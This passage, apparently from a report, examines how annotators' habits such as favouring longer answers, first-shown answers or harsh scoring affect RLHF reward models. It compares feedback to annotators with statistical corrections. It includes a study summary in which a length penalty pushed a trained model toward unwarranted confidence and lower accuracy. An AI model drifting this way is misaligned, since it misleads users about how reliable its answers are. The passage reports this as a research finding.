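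The effects on fairness were harder to see. In the basic version of the first experiment, workers predicted reoffending about equally often for black and white defendants, so there was little to correct. But the researchers also included some cases that black and white participants in an earlier study had judged very differently. In these cases, the gap between predictions for black and white defendants was much larger, especially among workers who did well on a test of reflective thinking. The table shows the rate of predicted reoffending for black defendants minus the rate for white defendants, in percentage points.

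| Version of the task | Less reflective workers | More reflective workers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 | 25 |
| Imaginary defendant of the other race | 5 | 24 |
| Earlier workers' predictions | 7 | 30 |
| Model's estimate | −3 | 7 |

Duan and colleagues had built the model so that it wrongly flagged black and white defendants at similar rates. Across all workers, those who saw its estimates had a reliably smaller gap than those who saw earlier workers' predictions or judged the imaginary defendant, but not a reliably smaller gap than those in the basic version. Workers may simply have adopted the model's answers, and the experiment did not test whether they stayed fairer after they stopped seeing its estimates. The researchers do not know why reflective workers had the larger gap.

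The imaginary defendant came closest in this experiment to showing workers their own bias, because they could compare their estimates for two people who differed only in race. It made almost no difference. This may be because someone who has just judged a black defendant and is then asked about an identical white one can guess the purpose of the question and give the same answer, without treating the next defendant any differently. A racial gap calculated from 100 separate cases would be harder to avoid in this way, but no workers in this experiment saw one.

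### Checklists and reminders

Earlier workers' verdicts can also bias people who label images or search results. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) lists this risk among twelve adapted from a checklist for business decisions. Task designers go through the checklist before collecting any data, and workers do not see it. Its questions include whether workers could get a sense of how others judged an item, whether an early item could become a reference point for later ones, and whether workers could overestimate their own skill.

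Draws and colleagues applied the list to three years of studies from a crowdsourcing conference and found that these biases could have affected the vast majority of the studies, but that researchers had rarely checked for them. The list helps identify problems, but it is not evidence that fixing them improves labels.

Changing the task has the advantage that annotators don't have to change their habits. If they favor whichever answer they see first, the company can show the answers in random order, so that the bias no longer favors any particular kind of answer. Random order can't correct Ines's preference for longer answers, because she favors them in either position.

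Some biases depend on what each worker believes. *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, proposed measuring them by comparing workers' opinions on a topic with their labels. The paper's example task was to spot biased statements. Suppose a worker who supports stricter gun laws marks 40% of the statements against such laws as biased and 15% of those in favor. A company could show the worker this pattern, but the statements against stricter laws might really be more biased. To find out, the company would need people with the opposite opinion to label the same statements.

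Duan and colleagues cite a later paper by the same three researchers, *Understanding and mitigating worker biases in the crowdsourced collection of subjective judgments* (2019), as an attempt to reduce bias by making people aware of it. A reminder that "opinions can affect your labels" would be a general warning, like the implicit bias message in the Italian teachers' online experiment. To be pattern feedback, it would have to include the 40% and 15% figures.

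### Scoring guides and closer contact

Feedback has looked more useful when workers write text instead of labelling it. In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (2012), Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to review six products they owned. One group got no feedback. Workers in a second group checked each of their own reviews against a scoring guide, which included statements such as "I compared this product to others". A third group got comments from an expert and an assessment based on the same guide. The expert assessed each review while the worker wrote the next one, and the worker read the assessment before starting the one after that. An expert who did not know which group a worker was in rated every review from 1 to 9.

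| | No feedback | Self-assessment | Expert assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 5.69 | 6.35 | 6.01 |
| Change in rating with each review | −0.03 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Workers who quit early | 47% | 78% | 61% |
| Workers in the analysis | 49 | 20 | 36 |

Both kinds of assessment led to higher ratings than no feedback, and the difference between the two kinds could be due to chance. The workers who assessed themselves overrated their reviews, giving them an average of 7.9 compared with the expert's 6.1. They still improved, probably because the guide made them look at what was missing from the review. This fits the idea that feedback helps when it directs attention to the task.

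The number of people who quit makes the result less certain. Suppose five writers would score 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, for an average of 6. If the weakest quits because of the extra work, the average rises to 6.5 although nobody writes any better. Dow and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference. Dropout is a less plausible explanation for the rise from one review to the next among the self-assessors, but only 20 of them were left. The 408 crowdworkers who later rated the reviews found no reliable difference between the groups.

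If an annotation company sends its annotators report cards and the least accurate ones resent them and leave, average accuracy will rise, and the company may wrongly conclude that the cards taught people something. To avoid this mistake, it should compare everyone who was sent a card with everyone who was not, including, as far as possible, those who left.

The workers in *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* also produced text, by holding conversations with a chatbot that answers from retrieved documents and correcting its answers. Researchers at IBM wanted conversations difficult enough to test such chatbots, but the seven in-house annotators and the 40 outside annotators all started with ones that were too easy. The researchers then advised the in-house annotators directly, in meetings and messages, and the outside annotators through an intermediary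 at their employer.

| Average per conversation | In-house, pilot | In-house, later | Outside, pilot | Outside, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 3.7 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Answers corrected | 1.5 | 7.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.0 | 17.1 | 4.5 | 7.3 |

The groups were similar in the pilot and far apart afterwards, but much of that difference comes from the in-house group's longer conversations and can't all be credited to direct contact. The two groups improved by similar amounts in the share of answers that annotators corrected, which rose from roughly 41% to 92% in-house and from 28% to 71% outside. The in-house annotators also had more experience, spent about twice as long on each conversation and earned an hourly wage. Reviewers accepted 87% of in-house conversations and 69% of outside ones, but the reviewers were the in-house annotators themselves.

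The advice consisted of comments and worked examples, not figures on anyone's habits. On-screen hints came somewhat closer to showing annotators their own patterns. They appeared when, for example, the current conversation had too few corrections or relied on too few different passages. In-house annotators thought losing these hints would harm their work considerably (4.3 on a scale from 1 to 5), while the outside group was less concerned (2.9). Such a hint is about a single conversation that the annotator can still change, so it avoids Omar's problem of not knowing which labels to correct.

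### Teaching people to choose as the algorithm expects

A company can also define a better label as one that its algorithm will interpret correctly. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could get people to choose the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. Participants watched pairs of short paths taken by a delivery van in a simple computer game and said which they preferred. Each move usually subtracted one point, a coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50.

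Suppose the destination is five moves away. On path A, the van drives three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin on the last one, for a score of −2. On path B, it drives three moves towards the destination and scores −3. Two rules for choosing between them give opposite answers:

- The score-so-far rule (researchers call it partial return) favors A, because −2 is better than −3.
- The best-final-score rule (based on what researchers call regret) favors B. From the end of path A, the van can still earn 50 − 8 = 42 points, for a final score of 40. From the end of path B, it can earn 50 − 2 = 48, for a final score of 45.

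Algorithms usually allow for some randomness in people's choices. Under the score-so-far rule, in its simplest form:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This gives A a probability of 73%. The same formula with the best final scores gives B more than 99%.

The algorithm has to infer the coin's value from people's choices. If people choose B because it brings the van closer to the destination, but the algorithm assumes that they compare the scores so far, it will wrongly infer that they dislike coins. This is because the two paths have the same number of moves, so their scores differ only because of the coin.

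Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to choose according to one rule or the other. In the first experiment, they displayed the relevant scores beside each path without telling people to use them. In the second, they taught people to calculate the scores, gave them a rule for choosing, and corrected their choices on practice pairs. In the third, they repeated this training but then asked people to judge paths in a new game about a spaceship. In the fourth, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". The table shows how often choices matched the intended rule, first in the comparison group and then in the group they tried to influence.

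| | Score so far | Best final score |
|---|---|---|
| Scores displayed | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| New question only | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Displaying the scores had a large effect, but it is impractical outside an experiment because the company would already need to know the values it wants to learn. Training also worked, except when people had to apply the harder rule in a new game. People who had learned that rule found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned the easier one, and the comparison group already followed the best-final-score rule fairly often. Changing the question had a smaller effect, and only for one rule. In a further experiment, where tunnels moved the van to random places, new questions did not reliably produce the intended change, and one pushed people's choices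 towards a different rule.

The first experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had only nine or ten. The statistical tests treated each person's roughly 50 choices as independent, so the results are less certain than the tests suggest. The researchers also excluded many people for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, including 33 of the 60 in the first experiment on wording.

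Choices that matched a rule more often were not always more useful to the algorithm. The researchers used the choices to estimate the game's point values, then checked whether a van guided by those estimates would drive nearly as well as possible. When people were trained in the score-so-far rule, far more of their choices matched it, but the resulting estimates led to worse driving than those from untrained people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a technical problem with that rule, under which quite different point values can explain the same choices. In the new game, training people in the best-final-score rule improved the estimates, although their choices matched the rule no more often.

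### Whose preference is it?

Someone who follows the algorithm's rule may no longer be saying what they want. After the training experiment, the researchers asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for the best-final-score rule and 4.2 for the score-so-far rule. People followed the second rule about as often as the first, despite agreeing with it much less. The researchers had also changed the question for people taught the second rule to "which path has the highest score so far?" Someone can answer that factual question correctly while preferring the other path.

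Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they tried to change only how people turn their values into choices, not the values themselves. This reply has some merit. If a driver likes coins and knows that the algorithm compares scores so far, choosing path A correctly conveys that coins are good. Choosing B would be more natural but would convey the wrong preference.

The reply works best in the game, where people knew what everything was worth and the researchers could compare the algorithm's estimates with the true values. Ines has no table of points for tact, completeness and accuracy. If the company taught her a rule and her choices then fitted its reward model better, it could not tell from the fit alone whether the model matched her values or she had adopted its assumptions. The company would need another test, such as asking people who had not learned the rule whether they liked the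 trained chatbot's answers.

For most preference labels on chatbots, the choice between these two rules matters little, because annotators compare single answers rather than sequences of actions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be more useful for longer tasks. People may also adjust their choices without any instruction. The researchers cite Treiman, Ho and Kool, who found that when people believe their answers will train an AI, they sometimes override their own judgment to teach it the norms they think it should have.

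The training gave people a rule and corrected them on individual practice pairs, which a report card would not do. A card for this game might read, "In 20 of 50 pairs, you chose the path with the lower score so far." Like Ines's 68%, that figure alone would not show whether anything was wrong.

### The promise of a personal profile

Annotators might work more carefully if they look forward to seeing feedback on their judgment patterns, even if the feedback teaches them nothing. Kühne and Kroh (2016), in *Using Personalized Feedback to Increase Data Quality and Respondents' Motivation*, tested a similar idea in an online survey of 843 people in Berlin. Before the personality questions, they told 439 randomly chosen participants that they would receive their own personality profile, compared with the German average. The other 404 answered the same questions without this promise.

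This experiment gave people the most complete profile of any in this group, including a comparison with others. But the profile described their personality rather than how they judge things. They also answered the questions before seeing it, so any difference in their first answers came from expecting the profile, not from its contents.

Kühne and Kroh predicted that people who expected a profile would take more care, since careless answers produce a meaningless one. They also predicted that some would give more flattering answers, or go back and change their answers after seeing the result. They report moderate differences between the groups on measures including skipped questions, response times and corrections. The people who expected a profile were also more satisfied with the survey. These findings don't show that their answers were more accurate, because the study had no independent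 measure of their personalities.

Annotators might respond in both of the predicted ways. Ines could read each pair more carefully because she wants her report card to mean something, but she could also start choosing shorter answers before the card arrives because she suspects what it will say. A personality profile is a small gift, whereas a report card from an employer may affect her next contract, so she would probably be more tempted to make the card look good. A company would miss this if it only looked at whether annotators like the cards.

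### What changes when nobody gives feedback

Annotators' labels also change for reasons unrelated to feedback. Markiewicz and colleagues studied 25 annotators who saw no summary of their habits. After two weeks of labelling other texts, each annotator relabelled their first 30, and the average time per text fell from 6.6 minutes to 5.9. They felt more competent but also found the work more demanding and were less satisfied with their performance. Agreement between annotators barely changed (Krippendorff's alpha went from 0.319 to 0.327).

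The group identified 1,821 persuasion techniques in the first round and 1,816 in the second, but annotators dropped about a third of their original labels and added others. Use of the label for persuading someone by being likeable fell by 25%, for instance, and use of the one for persuading someone by attaching a label to them rose by 46%. A card that only counted labels would have hidden these changes. If a company had told annotators after the first round that they overused the likeability label, it would have taken the later drop as proof that the message worked.

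These changes reflect more than practice. After the first round, all the annotators attended a session to ask questions and clear up misunderstandings, though none of the texts were discussed. The psychologists and communication experts described 3.3 possible consequences of giving in to persuasion per text in the second round, up from 2.3, while the other annotators stayed at about 2.5. Comparing experts who got cards with non-experts who did not would therefore be misleading.

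Labels can shift within a day as well. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) studied how people rated web pages for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The raters had passed a test, earned an hourly wage and knew their work was subject to checks. Their scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, were almost two points above average at two in the afternoon and well below average between two and six in the morning. Scores also differed by day of the week, in a pattern that varied by country. Within a working session, scores rose by about one point per hour and became less varied, while raters spent less and less time on each page. Thomas and colleagues think tiredness is the most likely explanation.

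These differences are too small to explain Ines's gap of half a point on a five-point scale, or 12.5 points out of 100. But the differences are large compared with the effects of some feedback. Hartwell and Campion's lenient interviewers lowered their averages by only 0.08 on a seven-point scale, or 1.3 points out of 100. Yearly averages smooth out the effects of hours and weekdays, but a company that compared Monday's labels with Friday's could easily mistake a weekday effect for a result of feedback, or miss a real result.

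Sometimes labels change because of something outside the work. In April 2021, one of Bing's quality measures, which usually varied by about 0.1 points, fell by almost 1.5 practically overnight. The researchers knew of no change to the search engine. The drop came mainly from raters in a few countries and coincided with the start of a major religious festival. When the company collected new labels, the score returned to normal. Thomas and colleagues can't be sure that the festival caused the drop, but if the company had sent out report cards that morning, they would have seemed a plausible cause.

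A randomly chosen comparison group deals with all of these problems, as long as its members label the same kinds of items on the same days. Practice, tiredness and festivals then affect both groups alike. Kühne and Kroh's design suggests adding a third group, which is promised a card but gets it only after the experiment. The difference between the comparison group and the third group would show the effect of the promise, and the difference between the third group and the annotators who get their cards straight away would show the added effect of seeing the figures.

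Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose annotators get 70% of 40 check pairs right on average, their true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of five points, and the card raises accuracy by three points. Researchers would need about 135 annotators in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, or about 60 if each annotator judged 200 check pairs. With ten annotators per group and 40 check pairs each, the card would have to raise accuracy by 11 or 12 points for the same chance of detection.

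## Which patterns reach a trained model, and whether to correct the annotator or the data

An experiment with 135 annotators per group is worth running only if the pattern on the card affects the model that the company trains. Some patterns disappear before training starts, and a short calculation can identify them before anyone designs a card. For the patterns that remain, the company can correct the labels with software instead of showing annotators a card.

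### What cancels when one person compares two answers

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. Each answer has a score r for how good it is, and

log-odds of choosing A over B = r(A) − r(B)

This is the formula behind the score-so-far rule in the delivery game, where an advantage of 1 meant winning 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until they fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that only differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the formula's assumptions and warns that real data often violate them.

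Suppose Ines does have such effects. Her impression of an answer might be

impression = r − C + w·length + t (only for the answer she sees first)

where C is her severity, w is her pull towards length and t is her tilt towards whatever comes first. Subtracting her impression of B from her impression of A, with A shown first, gives

log-odds of choosing A = r(A) − r(B) + w·(length of A − length of B) + t

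When Ines compares two answers, her severity doesn't affect which one she prefers, because she marks both down by the same amount. The same is true if she scores the answers separately and the company keeps only which one scored higher. There are two exceptions. If Ines scores answer A and Omar scores answer B, the difference in their severity counts for or against A. And if two answers deserve 2 and 1 on a scale whose lowest score is 1, but Ines scores everything a point too low, she has to give both a 1, and the difference between them is lost.

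The pull towards length does not average out over many labels. Suppose the shorter of two answers is better by 0.5 in log-odds. An annotator with no pull would choose the longer one 38% of the time. If the extra length adds 0.8 to Ines's log-odds of choosing the longer answer, they become −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, and she chooses it 57% of the time. A reward model trained on many such choices would learn that the longer answer is better by 0.3. Buying more labels from people like her would only make that wrong estimate more precise.

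Random ordering cancels most of the tilt. If t is 0.4, Ines chooses the longer answer 67% of the time when it comes first and 48% when it comes second, which averages 57%, the same as without the tilt. But if the tilt is very strong, her labels depend mostly on position and contain little information about the answers. With t at 2, the figures are 91% and 15%, which average 53%.

| Pattern | Effect on preference labels | Effect on absolute scores |
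|---|---|---|
| Severity | Cancels, with rare exceptions | Shifts every score |
| Pull towards length | Remains | Remains |
| Tilt towards the first answer | Random order balances it but leaves weaker labels | None if answers appear one at a time |

Ines's card could omit her average score if the project collects only comparisons. The average should stay on the card if the company trains only on answers above a certain score, or if annotators score different batches. Her tendency to favour longer answers matters whether the project collects comparisons or scores.

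### How strong the pull towards length is

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, measured how answer length relates to ratings in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. People rated up to four chatbots' answers to the same prompt from 1 to 100, and the paper analyzed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored about 5.6 points higher, after allowing for which chatbot wrote it, where it appeared and eleven other features. No other feature they measured was as strongly linked to the ratings. The raters also found longer answers more factual, so rating them higher isn't necessarily a mistake.

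People differed a good deal in how much weight they gave to length. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a normal curve, about one person in eleven marks longer answers down. A general warning that annotators favor long answers would make those people's bias against length worse.

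Asking annotators to compare answers instead of scoring them removes the effect of how harshly each one scores, but can leave a large length effect. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers judged legal work that an AI model had written at three levels of quality. They favored the better version 67% of the time when comparing two, and 54% when scoring each against a detailed guide. Comparing was also quicker, at a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7. But the better versions were usually longer. The researchers rewrote the worse versions to reverse the difference in length, and estimated that length accounted for about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Good legal work may need the extra words, so the two-thirds estimate is an upper limit on the bias.

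The pull may also reach trained models. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the PRISM preferences, and it became wordier and more flattering. The formula predicts this, although training can also lengthen answers for other reasons.

### Subtracting the pattern

The simplest correction to the data is to estimate a pattern and take it away. Ines averages half a point below her colleagues on the same pairs, so the company could add half a point to each of her scores. For raters who judge different work, Rudner (1992), in *Reducing Errors Due to the Use of Judges*, describes three methods:

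- Ordinary regression treats each score as true quality plus a fixed amount for the rater plus chance.
- Weighted regression does the same but counts consistent raters more.
- Imputation estimates the scores that each rater would have given to the work they did not see, and suits projects in which each rater judges only a few items.

Rudner reports that all three methods reduce error compared with plain averaging and typically change many pass-or-fail decisions on real data. The many-facet Rasch model serves the same purpose for scores with unequal steps.

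Length is harder to correct for because longer answers are often better. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) splits the reward into a quality part and a part that rises linearly with length, so that training can concentrate on quality. But if thorough answers are usually longer, the length part can include some of the reward for thoroughness. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether people's preferences should be independent of length at all, since users sometimes ask for more detail. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites research in which existing corrections went too far and performance suffered. Its narrower goal is that wordiness alone should never make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one. Like Ines, the software has a measure of how strong the preference for length is, but not of how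 much of that preference is error.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for every 100 tokens (word fragments) it wrote. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its results on a multiple-choice test held steady. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. The reward model evidently rewarded confidence as well as length, and once the penalty offset the reward for length, training pushed the model toward confidence instead.

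Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't reveal whether the correction moved a bias instead of removing it, even with perfect knowledge of which answers are good. Someone has to train a model with the corrected reward model and examine what that model writes. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed reported enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than moved. This weakens the case for correcting data, but it doesn't support using report cards instead, because annotators who stop rewarding length might also start rewarding something else.

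A gentler option is to weight some training pairs more heavily than others. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how giving each pair more weight would change a reward model's performance on different parts of a benchmark, then chooses weights that reduce the model's reliance on surface features. The method still requires a benchmark with correct answers.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

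Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates how reliable each annotator is without any expert labels. It needs several people to judge the same items, and it works in a loop:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each true answer.
2. Use those guesses to estimate how often each annotator gives each label when a given answer is true.
3. Recalculate the probability of each true answer, using these error rates to decide how much each vote counts.
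4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 3 uses this formula:

probability that t is true ∝ how common t is × the product, over annotators, of the chance that each would give their label if t were true

The method can handle a response bias because it keeps separate error rates for each true label. When Ines checked for harmful content, she flagged 60% of the harmful answers and 10% of the harmless ones. A flag from her multiplies the odds of harm by 6, and a pass multiplies them by 0.44. If half of the answers are harmful, an answer she flags has an 86% chance of being harmful, and one she passes has a 31% chance. The company can use her cautious flags well without asking her to change her threshold.

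Simulations show how much this helps when the assumptions hold. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), three, five or seven simulated annotators labelled each item, some of them deliberately misleading. Dawid and Skene's method recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels than a majority vote, while a simpler rule that gave each annotator a single weight barely beat the majority. Without misleading annotators, the method's advantage over either the simpler rule or the majority was smaller, at 3.0 to 3.5 points. Its advantage over the majority grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, as Ines and the students who missed cancerous cells did.

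Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) tried a similar method on real preference data in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They estimated the reliability of 227 annotators from 10,461 comparisons, then gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. The table shows how often a small model trained on the resulting data beat older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, the first of which adjusts for length.

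| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Every annotator counts equally | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Same, without the least confident labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Extra weight for agreement only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Estimated reliability only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from estimating reliability. Across two models, two datasets and three training methods, the full version did better in all twelve tests on the first benchmark and in ten of twelve on the second.

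It is less clear that the gains came from knowing who made each label. The second dataset did not record this, so Huang and colleagues treated each label's position in the list as if it were an annotator, and results still improved. In the first dataset, the method also classed 29% of comparisons as ties, up from 12%, and left them out of training, so part of the benefit may come from discarding close calls. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does not use annotators' identities. It gives each comparison a weight, from 1 for a label that reflects the true preference to 0 for one that reverses it. This relies on most comparisons being sound.

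None of these methods protects against a mistake that most annotators share. If two annotators consistently favor longer answers and a third does not, the loop will rate the third as unreliable because the other two agree. Noor, who recognizes insults that her colleagues miss, would lose influence in the same way. Some methods allow negative weights for people who dependably choose the worse answer. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) explains that reversing every weight and every reward fits the data equally well, so the company needs some trusted labels to know which group favors the worse answers.

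### Modelling each annotator

A company could instead fit a separate w and t for every annotator and either remove them or use them to predict what each person wants. Both approaches require good estimates for individuals, which take far more labels than most people provide. Chen and colleagues split each person's PRISM ratings into random halves and found that the weights from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.02, although their analysis of the whole group found real and stable differences between people.

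The participants had a median of six conversations each. In simulations with realistic differences between people, the correlation for length was 0.044. By the standard formula relating a test's reliability to its length, each person would need more than 60 conversations for the correlation to reach 0.5 and nearly 200 for it to reach 0.75. Ines's 200 pairs come close to that, though each has only two answers. A card for someone who had rated 20 answers would mostly reflect chance.

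Information about the rater also added little to predictions. A model without it ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model that still used none raised it by 1.11. In the *PRISM-X* experiment, 530 of the original participants returned two years later to compare chatbots without knowing which was which. Kirk and colleagues found that training on each person's own preferences was only marginally better than training on everyone's together.

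Anonymous labels make the task even harder. If half of the annotators prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, the pooled choices will split evenly, just as they would if nobody cared about length. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between two answers cannot reveal such groups, and that annotators would have to rank three or more answers to reveal them.

### Feedback breaks the adjustment

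Like the adjustment for severity, all of these corrections assume stable habits, which pattern feedback is meant to change.

Suppose Ines's pull towards length is 0.8 for the first half of a project, then falls to 0.2 after she reads her card. Software that estimates a single pull for the whole project will arrive at about 0.5 and subtract that throughout. In the earlier example, where the longer answer should win 38% of the time, the corrected figure would be 45% for her early labels and 31% for her later ones, so both halves of her data would be wrong even though the software estimated her average pull correctly.

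The company could estimate the annotator's habits separately before and after she sees the card, but each estimate would rest on half as many labels. A simpler option would be to show cards only during the first weeks, when buyers already expect to discard more of the work, and start measuring afterwards.

Even without feedback, annotators don't always repeat their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people made their choices again three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that the same person had given to near-identical items in PRISM. In 20% of these pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people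 often have no settled preference to measure, and make one up when asked.

In a second dataset, where annotators rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half gave ratings 13 points lower on average. This link makes their inconsistency more harmful than purely random inconsistency would be. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Some of the link may be an artifact, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, dropping "unreliable" annotators can change a dataset's standard of harm, and Ghafouri and colleagues do not know whether doing so would produce better reward models.

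### What a company would have to log

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a way to think about annotators who change. They rewrite the Bradley-Terry model so that an answer's score depends on the annotator's state, meaning their mood, attention and self-control at the time:

log-odds of choosing A in state s = r(A in state s) − r(B in state s)

The reward model then learns an average over the states people were in when they labeled. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from people under strain, who choose the more soothing of two equally good answers 65% of the time. The soothing answer wins 53% of the time overall, so the reward model scores it 0.12 higher. In the last stage of training, the odds of producing it rise by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. The percentages are illustrative,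 and evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, not from people who compare answers. But the arithmetic is the same if a fifth of the labels come from people whose report cards have just made them wary of long answers.

Preference datasets usually record the prompt, the answers and the choice, often the time, and sometimes who made it. They rarely record workload, breaks or what the person had been reading beforehand. Combining Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's list with the checks that Ghafouri and colleagues propose, and adding the cards themselves, gives a log like this:

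| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A code for each annotator | Separate one person's habits from the team's |
| Which answer came first | Measure the tilt |
| Some repeated pairs, and some with different wording | Measure how steady the labels are |
| Times, breaks and session lengths | Detect tiredness |
| Recent distressing material | Test for effects of strain |
| Changes to guidelines, tasks and AI models | Rule out other causes |
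| When each person opened a card, and what it showed | Separate labels before and after feedback |

The log should also record who works with whom. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 may provide only as much evidence as 48 independent annotators, if judgments within a group correlate at just 0.1. A company that tested cards by giving them to whole teams would therefore learn far less than it would from the same number of annotators working independently.

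### Cost, autonomy and surveillance

A report card costs almost nothing to produce, but experts have to judge the check pairs it relies on. An expert working at the speed of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* would take about 77 minutes to compare 40 pairs, which would cost $160 at that study's lower hourly rate of $125 and $1,280 at its higher rate of $1,000. The same 40 pairs can be used for every annotator on the project. Reliability weighting doesn't need experts, but it needs several people to judge each item, so a company that now buys one label per pair would have to pay for three or more. Repeating one pair in twenty to check annotators' consistency adds about 5% to the labeling cost.

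One clear advantage of adjustment is that the company can undo it. If the length correction turns out to be too strong, the company still has the original labels. But once Ines has read her card, nobody can find out what she would have chosen without it.

Neither remedy is clearly better for annotators' autonomy. Adjustment leaves Ines free to choose but discounts her choices without telling her. A card lets her object that the longer answers really were better, but it also pressures her to conform. Her objection should be taken seriously, because some of the pull toward longer answers is a taste that people know they have. Chen and colleagues found that participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. If the company wants to learn what people like, it should ask Ines whether she prefers detail before treating that preference as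 a fault.

A company that corrects its data instead of its annotators still holds a profile of each annotator as detailed as any card, and the annotator never sees it. The log is even more intrusive because it covers breaks and exposure to distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hope that such records would give companies a technical reason to offer better pay, psychological support and limits on harmful content, but a manager could also use them to find out who rests too often. Companies could reduce that risk by keeping annotators' names from managers and by never using reliability estimates to decide who gets work. Those estimates would be a poor guide anyway. In the data that Huang and colleagues analyzed, the annotators with the lowest reliability scores were mostly people who had labelled very few items, which gives a company little basis for judging them.
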